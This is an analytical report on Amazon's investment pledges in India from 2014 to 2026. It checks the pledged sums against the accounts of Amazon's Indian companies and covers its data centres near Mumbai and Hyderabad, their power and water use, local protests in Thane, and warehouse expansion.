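The school target of 4 million students by 2030 is more concrete, but Amazon may be close to meeting it. Its programme includes AI lessons, practical experiments, teacher training and tours that introduce pupils to technology careers. By late 2026 Amazon said its school programme, Amazon Future Engineer, had reached more than 3.5 million students in 22,000 government schools. It was also working with the state of Telangana to teach AI to a million students a year. Not all of the 3.5 million will have studied AI, but if Amazon counts them anyway, it could meet the target well before 2030.

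## Amazon's earlier pledges, 2014 to 2023, and what was spent

Amazon had been promising large sums to India for more than eleven years before the December 2025 pledge. Enough time has passed to check the oldest promises against the accounts of its Indian companies.

On 30 July 2014, about a year after Amazon.in opened, Amazon pledged $2 billion. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, said India was on track to reach $1 billion in gross sales faster than any other country Amazon had entered, Reuters reported (Bhattacharjee, 2014). The money was for online shopping, including new warehouses, according to *Going big* (Mazumdaru, 2014). That September, Bezos handed Amit Agarwal a cheque for the full amount and then posed on a lorry in Bengaluru. Agarwal announced the $35 billion pledge eleven years later.

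Bezos pledged another $3 billion in June 2016 at a Washington event that Modi attended, taking the total to more than $5 billion (Brunnstrom, 2016, *Bezos says Amazon to invest additional $3 billion in India*). He said the money was "in addition to the USD 2 billion announced in 2014", according to NDTV (2016). Meyer (2016), in *Amazon Makes Good On Its Indian Promise*, described Amazon as "cagey" about how or when it would spend the money.

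The January 2020 pledge was smaller but more specific. Amazon (2020) promised "an incremental US$1 billion" over five years to bring small businesses online, partly through 100 local centres offering help with product photographs, storage and delivery. In May 2023 AWS said it would invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. A month later Jassy met Modi in Washington and said Amazon's investment across all its businesses in India would total $26 billion by 2030.

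| Date | Amount | Period | Purpose | New that day | Restated or already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | $2 billion | none given | online shopping and warehouses | $2 billion | nothing |
| June 2016 | over $5 billion | none given | Indian operations | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| January 2020 | $1 billion | five years | bringing small businesses online | $1 billion, according to Amazon | nothing |
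| May 2023 | $12.7 billion | 2023 to 2030 | cloud infrastructure | up to $12.7 billion | perhaps part of a 2020 plan |
| June 2023 | $26 billion | all years to 2030 | all businesses | probably $2 billion to $3 billion | the rest |

The 2020 plan in the table was for AWS's second Indian region, in Hyderabad. Business Standard reported in November 2020 that AWS would spend ₹20,000 crore on the region, about $2.7 billion at the time. Lists of Amazon's pledges usually leave out this plan. AWS opened the region in November 2022. If the plan ran for several years, AWS can't have spent the whole amount by then, and the $12.7 billion may include the remainder.

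### The two Reuters figures of June 2023

Reuters' *Amazon commits to $15 billion India investment* described the June 2023 announcement as an additional $15 billion. A later Reuters report by Kalra and Nidumolu, *Amazon raises investment in India to $26 billion by 2030*, put the new money at $6.5 billion. The two reports subtracted different things from the same $26 billion total.

The $15 billion was Amazon's own figure. Amazon (2023) said it would invest that much over the next seven years. Jassy explained after the meeting that Amazon had "invested $11 billion till date", as quoted by the magazine Swarajya. So:

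$26 billion − $11 billion already invested = $15 billion still to come.

Kalra and Nidumolu subtracted earlier pledges instead. They took away AWS's May pledge, which Reuters converted from rupees as $12.9 billion, and $6.5 billion that Amazon had previously announced, mostly for online shopping:

$26 billion − $12.9 billion − $6.5 billion = $6.6 billion, or "around" $6.5 billion.

The figure of $6.5 billion appears twice by coincidence. Amazon's earlier shopping pledges of $2 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion total only $6 billion. But Daily Excelsior's *Amazon invests Rs 11,400 cr in India in FY20* put Amazon's commitments before the 2020 pledge of $1 billion at $5.5 billion, which is $500 million more than the first two pledges. The difference is probably a food-retail business, for which the government had approved an investment of ₹3,500 crore (roughly $550 million) by August 2017,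 according to Press Trust of India's *Amazon, Grofers get govt nod for Rs 3,700 cr FDI*. Telangana Today's *Amazon CEO pledges $26 billion investment in India by 2030* described the $6.5 billion as money Amazon had already invested, whereas Reuters called it a plan.

The $15 billion fairly describes what Amazon still intended to spend, but it is far too high as a measure of new promises because AWS had announced most of it a month before. Kalra and Nidumolu's $6.5 billion is closer but also too high, because they did not subtract the $3.7 billion that AWS had spent by the end of 2022, which counts toward the running total for all of Amazon's businesses. Subtracting that too, and using AWS's own figure of $12.7 billion, leaves $3.1 billion. Subtracting AWS's $12.7 billion from Amazon's $15 billion gives $2.3 billion.

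Either way, very little was left for anything except cloud computing. At $2.3 billion over seven years, Amazon would have been planning to spend about $330 million a year on shopping, delivery, payments and video combined. Its current plan has about $5.4 billion a year for the same businesses, about sixteen times as much. The cost of quick commerce doesn't explain a change of that size, so Amazon was almost certainly counting different things in 2023.

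### What the Indian accounts contain

Indian companies must file yearly accounts, and data services such as Tofler republish the main figures. Amazon splits its Indian business among several companies, so no single set of accounts covers all of it.

By March 2020 Amazon had put ₹35,697 crore of equity into its marketplace company, according to Tofler's *Amazon Seller Services Private Limited*. That is about $5.2 billion at ₹68 to the dollar, a rough average for the years when the money arrived. Amazon therefore appears to have kept its 2014 and 2016 pledges within six years, even without counting money put into its other Indian companies.

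In 2017 the news site Scroll reported that Amazon had invested $600 million in its Indian units since January, half of it for warehouses and data centres. In the year to March 2020 Amazon put about $1.5 billion (₹11,400 crore) into its marketplace, payments and wholesale companies, according to FashionNetwork's *Amazon India infuses Rs 11,400 crore in India in FY20* (2020). The same companies lost up to ₹7,899 crore that year, about 70 per cent of what they received.

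In August 2024 India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said Amazon was investing billions only to offset its losses and was doing the Indian economy no great service, according to Inc42's *Piyush Goyal Asks Ecommerce Players To Follow & Respect FDI Laws*. His criticism had some basis, since by March 2023 losses had used up about ₹38,900 crore of the marketplace company's ₹52,800 crore of equity.

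Part of Amazon's losses in India came from the cost of assets it built or bought. The marketplace company lost ₹22,570 crore in the five years to March 2024. About half of that, ₹11,181 crore, was depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment, software and other assets being used up. The rest went on costs such as delivery and marketing, which benefited customers and sellers but created no lasting assets.

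Amazon's 2020 pledge of $1 billion is harder to check. Inc42's *Amazon Infuses INR 2310 Cr In Indian Marketplace* (2020) reported two payments to the marketplace company in the first half of that year, worth ₹4,518 crore together. The company's equity rose by ₹17,150 crore (about $2.2 billion) in the three years to March 2023. That is more than twice the pledge, but the accounts don't separate spending on small businesses from the ordinary cost of running a marketplace. Outsiders also can't tell whether the $1 billion was "incremental", because Amazon never published what it would have spent otherwise.

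### AWS's spending

The data-centre company's accounts allow a better test, because its yearly spending on fixed assets roughly equals the rise in their value plus that year's depreciation. According to figures in Tofler's *Amazon Data Services India Private Limited*, the value rose by ₹9,477 crore in the year to March 2025 despite ₹4,545 crore of depreciation, so the company must have added about ₹14,022 crore of assets. The same calculation gives ₹7,079 crore for the year to March 2022, ₹9,285 crore for 2023 and ₹5,275 crore for 2024. These figures may include leased buildings, which accounting rules often treat as assets, so AWS may have spent less cash.

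The company's accounts make AWS's stated $3.7 billion for 2016 to 2022 believable. Amazon (2023) gave the rupee amount as ₹30,900 crore for the Mumbai region, including running costs. The accounts show that the company had added at least ₹22,700 crore of assets by March 2023 and spent another ₹3,900 crore on running costs over the last three years of that period, a total of ₹26,600 crore. Including depreciation and running costs from before 2020 would raise that total, while removing AWS's spending in Hyderabad would lower it. An exact match isn't possible, but the two amounts are of the same order.

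AWS also seems to be keeping up with its $12.7 billion pledge. In the two years to March 2025, it spent about ₹24,300 crore ($2.9 billion at ₹84 to the dollar) on assets and running costs. That is slightly less than the $3.2 billion it would have spent by then if the pledge were spread evenly over eight years. But it spent about $2 billion in the second year, above the even rate of $1.6 billion a year.

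If AWS kept up that pace until December 2025, it would have spent about $4.7 billion since January 2023. The unspent part of its 2023 pledge would then match December's $8 billion of cloud money. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes a steady pace after March 2025, but it is still good evidence that little of that cloud money was new.

Official FDI figures add less because DPIIT, the government department that compiles them, names the Indian company and the foreign investor only for equity payments. From March 2021 to March 2025, the equity of Amazon's marketplace, data-centre and delivery companies rose by about ₹41,100 crore, roughly $5.1 billion. The Reserve Bank of India's *Foreign Direct Investment Flows to India*, which uses a narrower measure than gross FDI, gives a total of $199 billion for India over those four financial years. Amazon's share would be about 2.6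 per cent, which is large for one company.

### From $11 billion to $40 billion

Jassy said in June 2023 that Amazon had invested $11 billion in India. Amazon (2025) put the total at nearly $40 billion in December 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean Amazon invested $29 billion in two and a half years, or $11.6 billion a year. If the later total only runs to the end of 2024, as Agarwal has said, the rate was over $19 billion a year. The $48 billion plan, at $9.6 billion a year, would then be a sharp cut.

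A change of definition is a much better explanation, and the accounts support it. The table shows the equity in Amazon's main Indian companies and what they paid their staff. The figures for the smaller companies come from Tofler's *Amazon Transportation Services Private Limited*, *Amazon Web Services India Private Limited* and *Amazon Pay (India) Private Limited*, and from Infyner's *Amazon Retail India Private Limited*. Those for the engineering company come from Tofler's *Amazon Development Centre (India) Private Limited*.

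| Business | Equity, March 2023 | Pay, year to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | ₹52,847 crore | ₹2,795 crore |
| Data centres | ₹17,769 crore | ₹154 crore |
| Payments | ₹10,832 crore (later figure) | no figure |
| Food retail | ₹4,998 crore (later figure) | no figure |
| Delivery | ₹1,760 crore | ₹603 crore |
| AWS sales | ₹340 crore | ₹1,894 crore |
| Engineering | almost nothing | ₹18,232 crore |
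| Total | about ₹88,500 crore | about ₹23,700 crore |

The ₹88,500 crore was worth $10.8 billion at the exchange rate of early 2023, and nearer $12 billion at the rates of the years when the money arrived. The total would be slightly lower if the payments and food companies received some of their equity after March 2023. Jassy's $11 billion is therefore close to what Amazon had paid into its Indian companies, but he didn't define the figure, so the match could be a coincidence.

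The $11 billion can't have included all of employees' pay. Five of these companies paid their staff about $6.8 billion in the three years to March 2023 alone. Adding AWS's $3.7 billion brings the total to $10.5 billion, which would leave half a billion dollars for everything else Amazon had done in India since 2010, including the whole marketplace. Amazon describes the nearly $40 billion as including employees' pay.

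The engineering company matters most here. Its share capital is ₹1.71 lakh (about $2,000), so it adds almost nothing to a count of equity, but it paid its employees ₹19,089 crore (about $2.3 billion) in the year to March 2025.

The accounts allow only a rough check on whether pay explains the whole gap. The same five companies had added at least ₹79,700 crore of lasting assets by their latest accounts, which run to March 2024 for two of them and March 2025 for the rest. Their pay over the five years to March 2025 was about ₹101,900 crore, assuming it stayed level in the last year for the two with older accounts. Pay for the 2010s has to be estimated, and would total around ₹41,300 crore if it had grown by 28 per cent a year, as the engineering company's sales did in the year to March 2021.

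| | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting assets | at least ₹79,700 crore | about $10 billion |
| Pay, April 2020 to March 2025 | ₹101,900 crore | about $12.7 billion |
| Pay, April 2010 to March 2020 | ₹41,300 crore (estimate) | about $6 billion |
| Total | about ₹222,900 crore | about $29 billion |

That is nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. The payments and food companies, films and series would add something. The remaining $11 billion or so probably includes other running costs. The marketplace company alone spent ₹95,300 crore, about $12 billion, on costs other than pay and goods in the five years to March 2024. Some of that went to Amazon's own delivery company, so adding all of it would count some money twice. But Amazon could reach $40 billion in actual spending by including a good part of such costs.

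On the same count of assets and pay, Amazon had invested about $20 billion by March 2023, so only about $9 billion of the $29 billion came in the next two years. Most of the apparent jump from $11 billion to nearly $40 billion came from older spending that Amazon had left out of the 2023 figure.

The accounts also provide a better baseline for judging the 2026 plan than an average going back to 2010. In the year to March 2025, Amazon spent roughly $5.2 billion on assets and pay in India. That count leaves out some costs, and if they make up the same share of the total as they do of the $40 billion, Amazon spent around $7 billion. Depending on which figure is used, the planned $9.6 billion a year would be an increase of between a third and 85 per cent, far less than the fourfold rise calculated from the long average. For cloud infrastructure alone, the plan would roughly double the $2 billion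 that AWS spent that year.

### Whether Amazon has kept its promises

Amazon has a good case that it kept its earlier pledges. It put in the money it promised in 2014 and 2016, and AWS was close to schedule on the 2023 pledge when Amazon enlarged it. Amazon also met its export target on time, although the total counts exports since 2015 and so includes some from before it set the target in 2020. The target was originally $10 billion by 2025. Amazon later raised it to $20 billion and announced in October 2025 that it had passed the higher figure (Amazon, 2025).

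Amazon had also promised to "digitise" 10 million small businesses by 2025. It counted 6.2 million in June 2023 and 12 million by December 2024, so nearly half the total came in those 18 months. The increase may be real growth, but a change in how Amazon counts could explain some of it.

Amazon has published a review of its 2020 pledges that covers small businesses, exports and jobs but doesn't mention the $1 billion. This leaves the one promise about money without a public accounting. The omission is probably an oversight rather than an attempt to hide anything, given how much equity the marketplace company received.

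Amazon's progress toward its $26 billion pledge depends on how investment is defined. Measured by equity, Amazon had reached only about $12 billion by March 2025, far behind the pace it needed. Measured by assets and pay, it had reached about $20 billion before Jassy made the pledge and probably passed $26 billion within two years. The new total in Amazon's December 2025 announcement overtook the pledge five years before its deadline, and the announcement doesn't mention the $26 billion or whether Amazon had kept its promise.

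Companies sometimes abandon pledges of this kind, but Amazon has not done so in India, which is a reason to expect that it will spend heavily there and eventually report that it reached $48 billion. Its record gives less reason to expect that it will count the total the same way in 2030 as it did in 2026, because it has already changed what it counts once and has never published a reconciliation of the old and new totals.

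The cloud part of the commitment should be the easiest to track. At ₹93 to the dollar, $21 billion is about ₹195,000 crore, or ₹39,000 crore a year. In the year to March 2025, the data-centre company's assets and running costs came to about ₹16,900 crore. If Amazon is carrying out the plan, that figure should more than double in the accounts for the next few years, although a slow first year would be only weak evidence that it isn't.

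## Data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad

Amazon plans to spend $21 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in India from 2026 to 2030, which will greatly increase computing power in both of the regions AWS already has there. It did not announce a third region in June 2026, and it has not said how it will divide the money between Mumbai and Hyderabad.

### Sites around Mumbai

Amazon opened its Mumbai region in 2016. Its website lists three zones there, each with one or more data centres. Leaked company records put the number of data centres at 16, according to Sushmita's *‘Dirty Energy Empire’* (2025). Amazon probably rents many of them. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) explains that outside the United States, Amazon usually leases whole buildings or space in shared ones. Outsiders easily miss data centres that Amazon doesn't own.

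Amazon is now building much larger sites of its own. The best known is at Balkum in Thane, a city next to Mumbai, on a plot of 53 or 54 acres. India Today put the investment there at about ₹47,000 crore, or $5 billion, in an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026). That is equal to nearly a quarter of the $21 billion cloud plan. Amazon's public statement about Thane doesn't give the site's capacity in megawatts.

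AWS has applied for environmental clearance for another site, near Taloja in Navi Mumbai, where it wants to build four seven-storey data centres and two smaller support buildings on 49 acres, with a combined capacity of 473 megawatts. The stated cost is $429.8 million, less than $1 million a megawatt, which is far too little to include the servers. In AWS's first plan for Hyderabad, more than 90 per cent of the money was for computers and storage equipment, according to The Hans India's *Amazon to Set Up Two Data Centres in Telangana*. If the buildings at Taloja are also a tenth of the cost, the full cost would be over $4 billion.

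AWS bought the Taloja land in late 2024 for ₹450 crore. It bought another 38 acres at Palava, also near Navi Mumbai, that December.

### Sites around Hyderabad

AWS first planned two data centres for the Hyderabad region, in the villages of Chandanvelly and Meerkhanpet. Etemaad Daily reported a cost of ₹11,624 crore, then about $1.6 billion, and a combined area of about 149,000 square metres. The state of Telangana approved them in 2020 on several conditions, including green building methods and as much renewable energy as possible, according to The Hindu. The region opened in November 2022. By January 2025 AWS had three sites running there and had spent about $1 billion on them, Deccan Herald reported.

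Spending in Hyderabad has been slow. Amazon says it had invested more than $1.3 billion in the region by the end of 2025. In rupees, that is close to the original budget for the first two sites, and roughly half of the ₹20,000 crore planned in 2020 for the whole region.

Telangana has allotted AWS much more land for the next phase, with 202 acres in Bharat Future City, a new city the state is developing outside Hyderabad, and 98 acres in Chandanvelly, according to Deccan Chronicle. Together, the two sites are more than twice the size of the three new plots around Mumbai. AWS formally began construction in Bharat Future City on 15 July 2026, but its announcement did not give a capacity or an opening date.

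### The agreements with the two states

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, AWS and the government of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, exchanged a signed memorandum of understanding, which is usually not binding. AWS planned to spend $8.3 billion on the Mumbai region by 2030, and Amazon (2025) estimated that this would support 81,300 full-time jobs a year at suppliers such as builders and power companies. Few of those jobs would be inside the data centres. AWS also trains students in Hyderabad to run data centres, and it had hired 110 of its 250 trainees there by July 2026.

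At the same forum, AWS promised Telangana ₹60,000 crore, then worth about $7 billion, which ThePrint described as new investment. AWS and the state signed a framework agreement that December, at a summit that ended the day before Amazon announced its $35 billion pledge. AWS has 14 years to spend the money, an average of $500 million a year. In return, the state promised infrastructure and simpler procedures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AWS to Invest USD 7 Billion to Expand Data Centre Expansion*.

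AWS has evidently been able to deal with both Devendra Fadnavis, the Maharashtra chief minister from Modi's party, and A. Revanth Reddy, the Telangana chief minister from Congress, Modi's main national rival.

| Announcement | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS pledge, May 2023 | $12.7 billion | 2023 to 2030 | both regions |
| Maharashtra agreement, January 2025 | $8.3 billion | to 2030 | Mumbai, as part of the 2023 pledge |
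| Telangana agreement, December 2025 | $7 billion | 14 years | Hyderabad |
| Amazon's cloud plan, June 2026 | over $21 billion | 2026 to 2030 | both regions |

### How far the pledges overlap

Much of the money appears in the table more than once, so the $49 billion sum of its entries is too high. At the time of the Maharashtra agreement, Amazon said the $8.3 billion was part of the $12.7 billion it had pledged in 2023. That leaves $4.4 billion for Hyderabad.

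The similarity between Maharashtra's $8.3 billion and the roughly $8 billion for cloud infrastructure in the December 2025 pledge is probably a coincidence. The $8.3 billion was for Mumbai alone, and if it ran from 2023, like the earlier pledge it was part of, AWS had already spent a good part of it by December 2025.

AWS had spent an estimated $4.7 billion of the whole 2023 pledge, and the $8 billion or so left is still the better match. It had put about $1.3 billion into Hyderabad in total, so at least $3.4 billion of the $4.7 billion must have gone to Mumbai. On these estimates, AWS still had up to $4.9 billion to spend in Mumbai and at least $3.1 billion in Hyderabad.

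AWS's $7 billion agreement with Telangana may not have required any extra spending this decade. If the money were spread evenly over 14 years, about $2.5 billion would fall between 2026 and 2030, less than the $3.1 billion AWS already needed to spend in Hyderabad to complete its 2023 pledge. The state called the $7 billion "newly announced", which could still be true of the part for the 2030s.

Amazon has not said how these sums relate. In July 2026 it said that the Bharat Future City site was part of the $21 billion. The News Minute described the same site as part of Telangana's ₹60,000 crore, so at least some of the money is counted in both.

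The $13 billion that Amazon added in June appears to be new. The two state agreements account for between $7 billion and $12 billion of the $21 billion, depending on how quickly AWS spends the Telangana money, so at least $9 billion falls outside both. Reddy has already asked for more of it, inviting Amazon at the groundbreaking to invest ₹1 lakh crore (nearly $11 billion) in Telangana by 2034.

### What customers can use

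Most customers will use the new buildings for ordinary cloud computing, such as storing files and running websites and databases. For AI, Amazon emphasises its Trainium chips and a service called Bedrock.

Trainium is a chip that Amazon designed to train and run AI models. Customers rent it by the hour as an alternative to chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. It can be cheaper because Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, but programmers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and adapt it again if they leave AWS. Amazon has not said how many Trainium chips it will install in India.

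Bedrock is for customers who want to use an AI model without managing chips. A bank's customer-service program, for example, sends a question to Bedrock, which runs it through a model from Amazon or another developer and returns the answer. The bank usually pays by the amount of text. It can switch models without buying equipment, but for many models it doesn't get a copy to run elsewhere.

Storing data in an Indian region doesn't guarantee that AWS will process it there. Bedrock has options that send a request to another region when the nearest one is busy or doesn't have the model. A customer that needs everything to stay in India has to check where its requests go as well as where its files are.

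### Data in India and control of the technology

In the June announcement, Jassy praised Modi's vision of an "Atmanirbhar", or self-reliant, India. The data centres reduce India's reliance on data centres abroad, but it still depends on a foreign supplier. Amazon designs the chips, writes the software that runs the cloud and sets the prices. It also remains subject to the CLOUD Act wherever it stores data.

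The Indian government already restricts some of its own work to data centres of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), its information-technology agency, rather than allowing it in any data centre in India. In February 2026, Amazon (2026) said it would work with Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, to supply NIC's cloud programme with Outposts, AWS equipment that runs in a customer's own building. The government controls the building and can keep the data there, but it still relies on Amazon for the hardware design and software updates.

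A foreign supplier can also stop serving a customer whose computers and staff are all in India. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Amazon was not involved, but an AWS customer could face the same problem if the United States imposed sanctions on it.

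Encryption doesn't protect a customer against losing the service. For that, a customer needs copies of its data outside AWS and software that can run on another company's machines. Many companies will reasonably decide that the risk is too small to justify the expense, but it is easier to justify for a government payment system or a hospital network.

### Electricity

The leaked records show that Amazon's Mumbai data centres used 624,518 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 71 megawatts. That average is under 2 per cent of Mumbai's peak demand in 2025, which was close to 4,500 megawatts according to Tech Policy Press. Taloja, one of the new sites, could draw more than six times as much as all of Amazon's Mumbai data centres did in 2023.

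Two coal plants that supply Mumbai, one run by Tata and the other by Adani, were due to close in 2024. The authorities reversed that decision in late 2023, after Tata argued that electricity demand was rising too fast. Sushmita found that data centres were the biggest single cause Tata gave for the rising demand, and that Adani expected them to account for most new demand. Tata's plant is in Mahul, a crowded district with very polluted air, and will now run for at least five more years.

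Amazon told Sushmita that it was not the cause of Mumbai's emissions problems. The claim has some merit, since 71 megawatts of demand would hardly be enough to keep two coal plants open. But the power companies were planning for future data centres, and Amazon is building some of the biggest.

Amazon also says it has invested in 53 Indian solar and wind projects that generate over 4 million megawatt-hours a year. That is more than six times what its Mumbai data centres used in 2023, but about the same as Taloja would use if it ran at full capacity all year (4.1 million megawatt-hours). Several of the projects are in other states, and solar farms generate nothing at night, when Mumbai still needs local power stations.

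In Thane, residents fear that the data centre will cause power cuts. Amazon says it will take electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid through its own substation, without using the local network that supplies homes. This should prevent the site from overloading the neighbourhood's cables and transformers, but homes could still lose power if the region runs short, because both draw on the same grid. Residents also worry about who would have priority in a shortage, because data centres count as essential services, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

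Cooling adds a good deal to a data centre's electricity use. Power usage effectiveness is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount its computers use. AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.40 for Mumbai and 1.43 for Hyderabad in 2025. In Mumbai, then, cooling and other equipment use 40 units of electricity for every 100 the computers use. Both figures have fallen since 2023, when they were 1.44 and 1.50, but the worldwide AWS average was 1.15 in 2024. India's heat accounts for some of the difference, and cooling without water may also contribute.

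### Water and heat

Protesters said in July that Amazon's planned data centre in Thane would need at least 12 million litres of water a day, according to Senjo (2026), in *Mass protest erupts over Amazon's data centre plan near Mumbai*. Amazon's figure is 125,000 litres, about a hundredth as much. Of that, 115,000 litres would be treated sewage for watering plants and 10,000 would be for employees' drinking water and toilets.

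The two sides are describing different kinds of cooling. Many data centres cool their air by evaporating water, which absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat per litre. Evaporating 12 million litres a day would remove about 330 megawatts of heat, so the protesters' figure is realistic for a large site with evaporative cooling. But Amazon says Thane will use a closed loop, in which the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes and releases its heat to the outside air. The company also says its permit applications use estimates from early designs, which might be where the higher figure came from.

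Amazon's number is the more credible one for Thane, since the company says the approved water supply there is only 10,000 litres a day. Its wider claim, that none of its Indian data centres currently uses water for cooling, is harder to reconcile with its own documents. AWS describes using evaporative cooling in the fact sheet when the outside air is too warm, though this may be standard text it uses for every country. AWS also withdrew 384 million litres of water in Mumbai in 2025, as much as eight sites like Thane would use by Amazon's estimate, and another 56 million litres in Hyderabad. AWS doesn't explain what the water was for.

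Even so, these amounts are modest. Thane's supposed 12 million litres a day would be more than 11 times what AWS withdrew in all of Mumbai. The research firm Mordor Intelligence estimated that Indian data centres used about 150 billion litres in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back* (2026). AWS's withdrawals are about 0.3 per cent of that, though its figures may leave out buildings it rents.

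Amazon says it returned 120 per cent of the water it used in India in 2025, through projects such as lake restoration. Its biggest project near Mumbai, in a river basin north of the city, should replenish 1.3 billion litres a year once it is complete in 2027, according to Amazon (2025). This is worthwhile, but it wouldn't supply Thane with water during a shortage.

In May 2026 a group called Scientists for People raised a similar dispute in Telangana, asking the state to review the clearances of several large data centres, including some linked to Amazon and some to CtrlS, an Indian company. Their main example was a 278-megawatt project at Peddavedu with almost no water for cooling. They argued that this was impossible unless the project used energy-intensive dry cooling or data had been withheld, according to Counterview's *Scientists flag ‘serious omissions’ in Telangana data centre environmental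 clearances* (2026). The article doesn't identify the project's owner. Dry cooling is an ordinary explanation, and Amazon says it will use it in Thane. The scientists have a stronger case for asking developers to disclose the cooling method, because it determines how much extra electricity a site needs.

Closed-loop cooling also releases heat into the air nearby, and almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. At Taloja, 473 megawatts on 49 acres would be about 2,400 watts per square metre, more than twice the power of full midday sunshine on the same ground. Wind and tall exhausts would spread the heat, so the neighbours would feel far less than that. But the source is large enough that Amazon's statement about Thane, that the heat will dissipate "without affecting the air temperature in nearby communities", needs evidence. The statement doesn't cite a measurement or a model.

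### Generators and noise

Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. The Thane site would have nearly 190, according to India Today, while the leased data centres Amazon was using in Mumbai in 2025 had 41, and permission was being sought for more. If Thane's generators are the same size as those at Peddavedu, where 110 back up 278 megawatts, a rough guess at the site's capacity is 480 megawatts, similar to Taloja's.

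Amazon says the generators will mostly run for short midday tests. If AWS tested each one separately for half an hour a month, the tests would take about three hours a day on average. Testing several together would take less time but be louder. During a long power cut, all the generators could run at once, and the Telangana scientists complained that nobody had modelled the pollution from that.

Amazon promises to reduce noise with sound-dampening materials and enclosures, and to comply with the legal limits, which for residential areas are 55 decibels by day and 45 at night. Sharad Agarwal, who runs the data-centre company Sify Infinit Spaces, said in September that he would never build a data centre in a residential area.

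### Protests in Thane and progress on the ground

More than 1,000 people living near the Thane site say the project went ahead without proper consultation. Amazon says the environmental documents have been on a government website since it applied, and that newspapers published the approval. Both accounts may be accurate. Telangana's authorities classify data centres as building projects, which Indian rules exempt from the public hearings required for many factories and power stations. If Maharashtra's authorities classified the Thane project the same way, Amazon could have followed every rule without anyone consulting residents.

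Residents also object to the loss of trees. Amazon's permit allowed it to fell 239 trees and move 77, and the company says it has planted 2,209 on the site to compensate. Saplings will take years to replace the greenery that people in nearby towers used to see.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. On 25 June 2026, the day Jassy met Modi in Delhi, a member of Maharashtra's ruling coalition raised their effects in the state's upper house. The industries minister responded by announcing an expert committee under Anil Kakodkar, a nuclear scientist, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres* (2026). The minister also said Maharashtra wanted 30 to 40 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, at least six times Mumbai's peak electricity demand. In July, Thane's MP, who also belongs to the coalition, called for a halt to construction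 and an independent review.

Hundreds of residents protested in July and again on 8 September, but the work continued, and Reuters photographed excavators on the site on 22 September. A person familiar with Amazon's planning told Reuters that the company was not very worried, because officials had indicated that the protests would pass. Amazon was nevertheless preparing to explain its plans to residents. In Virginia, it paused a 2024 proposal for three data centres after similar complaints.

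Maharashtra set up the Kakodkar committee in mid-October, nearly four months after announcing it. On 24 October Aaditya Thackeray, an opposition legislator, asked the chief minister to hold back the project until the committee reported, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Aditya Thackeray Seeks Stay On Amazon Data Centre*. He had earlier said his party would move the data centre if it returned to power.

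| New site | Land | Size, where known | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thane | 53–54 acres | about ₹47,000 crore | excavation under way in September 2026; state review since October |
| Taloja | 49 acres | 473 megawatts | application for environmental clearance |
| Palava | 38 acres | not announced | land bought in December 2024 |
| Bharat Future City | 202 acres | not announced | groundbreaking in July 2026 |
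| Chandanvelly, additional land | 98 acres | not announced | land allotted |

None of these sites appears to have been close to opening by early December 2026. The first Hyderabad data centres took almost three years to go from environmental approval to opening, a period that included the pandemic. If Thane and Bharat Future City take that long from the start of construction, they will open in 2029, and AWS will buy most of their servers near the end of the five-year plan. Maharashtra's next state election is also due in 2029. A delay of a year or two at Thane would push part of its $5 billion beyond 2030.

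## Warehouses, delivery and the other spending

About $27 billion of Amazon's $48 billion plan is for spending other than AI and cloud infrastructure. Amazon has given details of only a small part of that $27 billion, mainly the warehouses, delivery stations and workers' benefits it planned for 2026.

### The buildings planned for 2026

A parcel from Amazon.in usually goes from a fulfilment centre to a sort centre, where workers group parcels by destination, and then to a delivery station near the customer. In early September, Amazon (2026) reported that it had fulfilment centres in 15 states and close to 2,000 delivery stations, including its partners'.

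Amazon has largely carried out its building plans for ordinary deliveries. Its quick-commerce service, Amazon Now, still has a long way to go.

| | Plan | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment centres | more than 20 in 2026 | 20 by mid-September |
| Sort centres | no figure in the June plan | 6 by mid-September |
| Delivery stations | over 100 in 2026 | 150 by mid-September |
| Cities with Amazon Now | more than 300, no date | more than 120 on 1 October |
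| Rest centres for delivery workers | 250 by the end of 2026 | 100 in May |

The new buildings increase Amazon's storage space by half, to 64 million cubic feet, according to Business Standard's *Quick commerce becomes the new battleground as festive season approaches* (2026). Amazon announced 160,000 seasonal jobs for the autumn festivals, only about 7 per cent more than in 2025, so temporary work did not grow as much as storage space, at least in the first season.

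### What the named items cost

The only figure Amazon has given for these plans is $300 million, for a programme it announced in April 2026. Amazon has since said the programme includes several other schemes, so adding their costs to the $300 million would count them twice. These schemes include better insurance for delivery workers, announced in May, and more than 100 larger warehouses for Amazon Now, announced on 17 June (Amazon, 2026). The programme also pays for part of Sammaan (Hindi for "respect"), a welfare scheme for delivery workers that began later in June.

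The previous year's programme gives a rough idea of building costs. Amazon (2025) says that $233 million in 2025 "enabled" 17 fulfilment centres, six sort centres and 75 delivery stations, an average of $2.4 million per site. At that price, the 176 sites in the table would cost about $420 million, more than the whole $300 million programme. But most of the 2026 sites are delivery stations, which are presumably cheaper than fulfilment centres, and Amazon says the 2025 money also paid for safety measures and technology.

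The average is low partly because other companies pay some of the cost. Logistics companies run the fulfilment and sort centres that Amazon opened before the 2025 festivals. If Amazon rents such buildings, much of their cost will appear later as rent and service fees.

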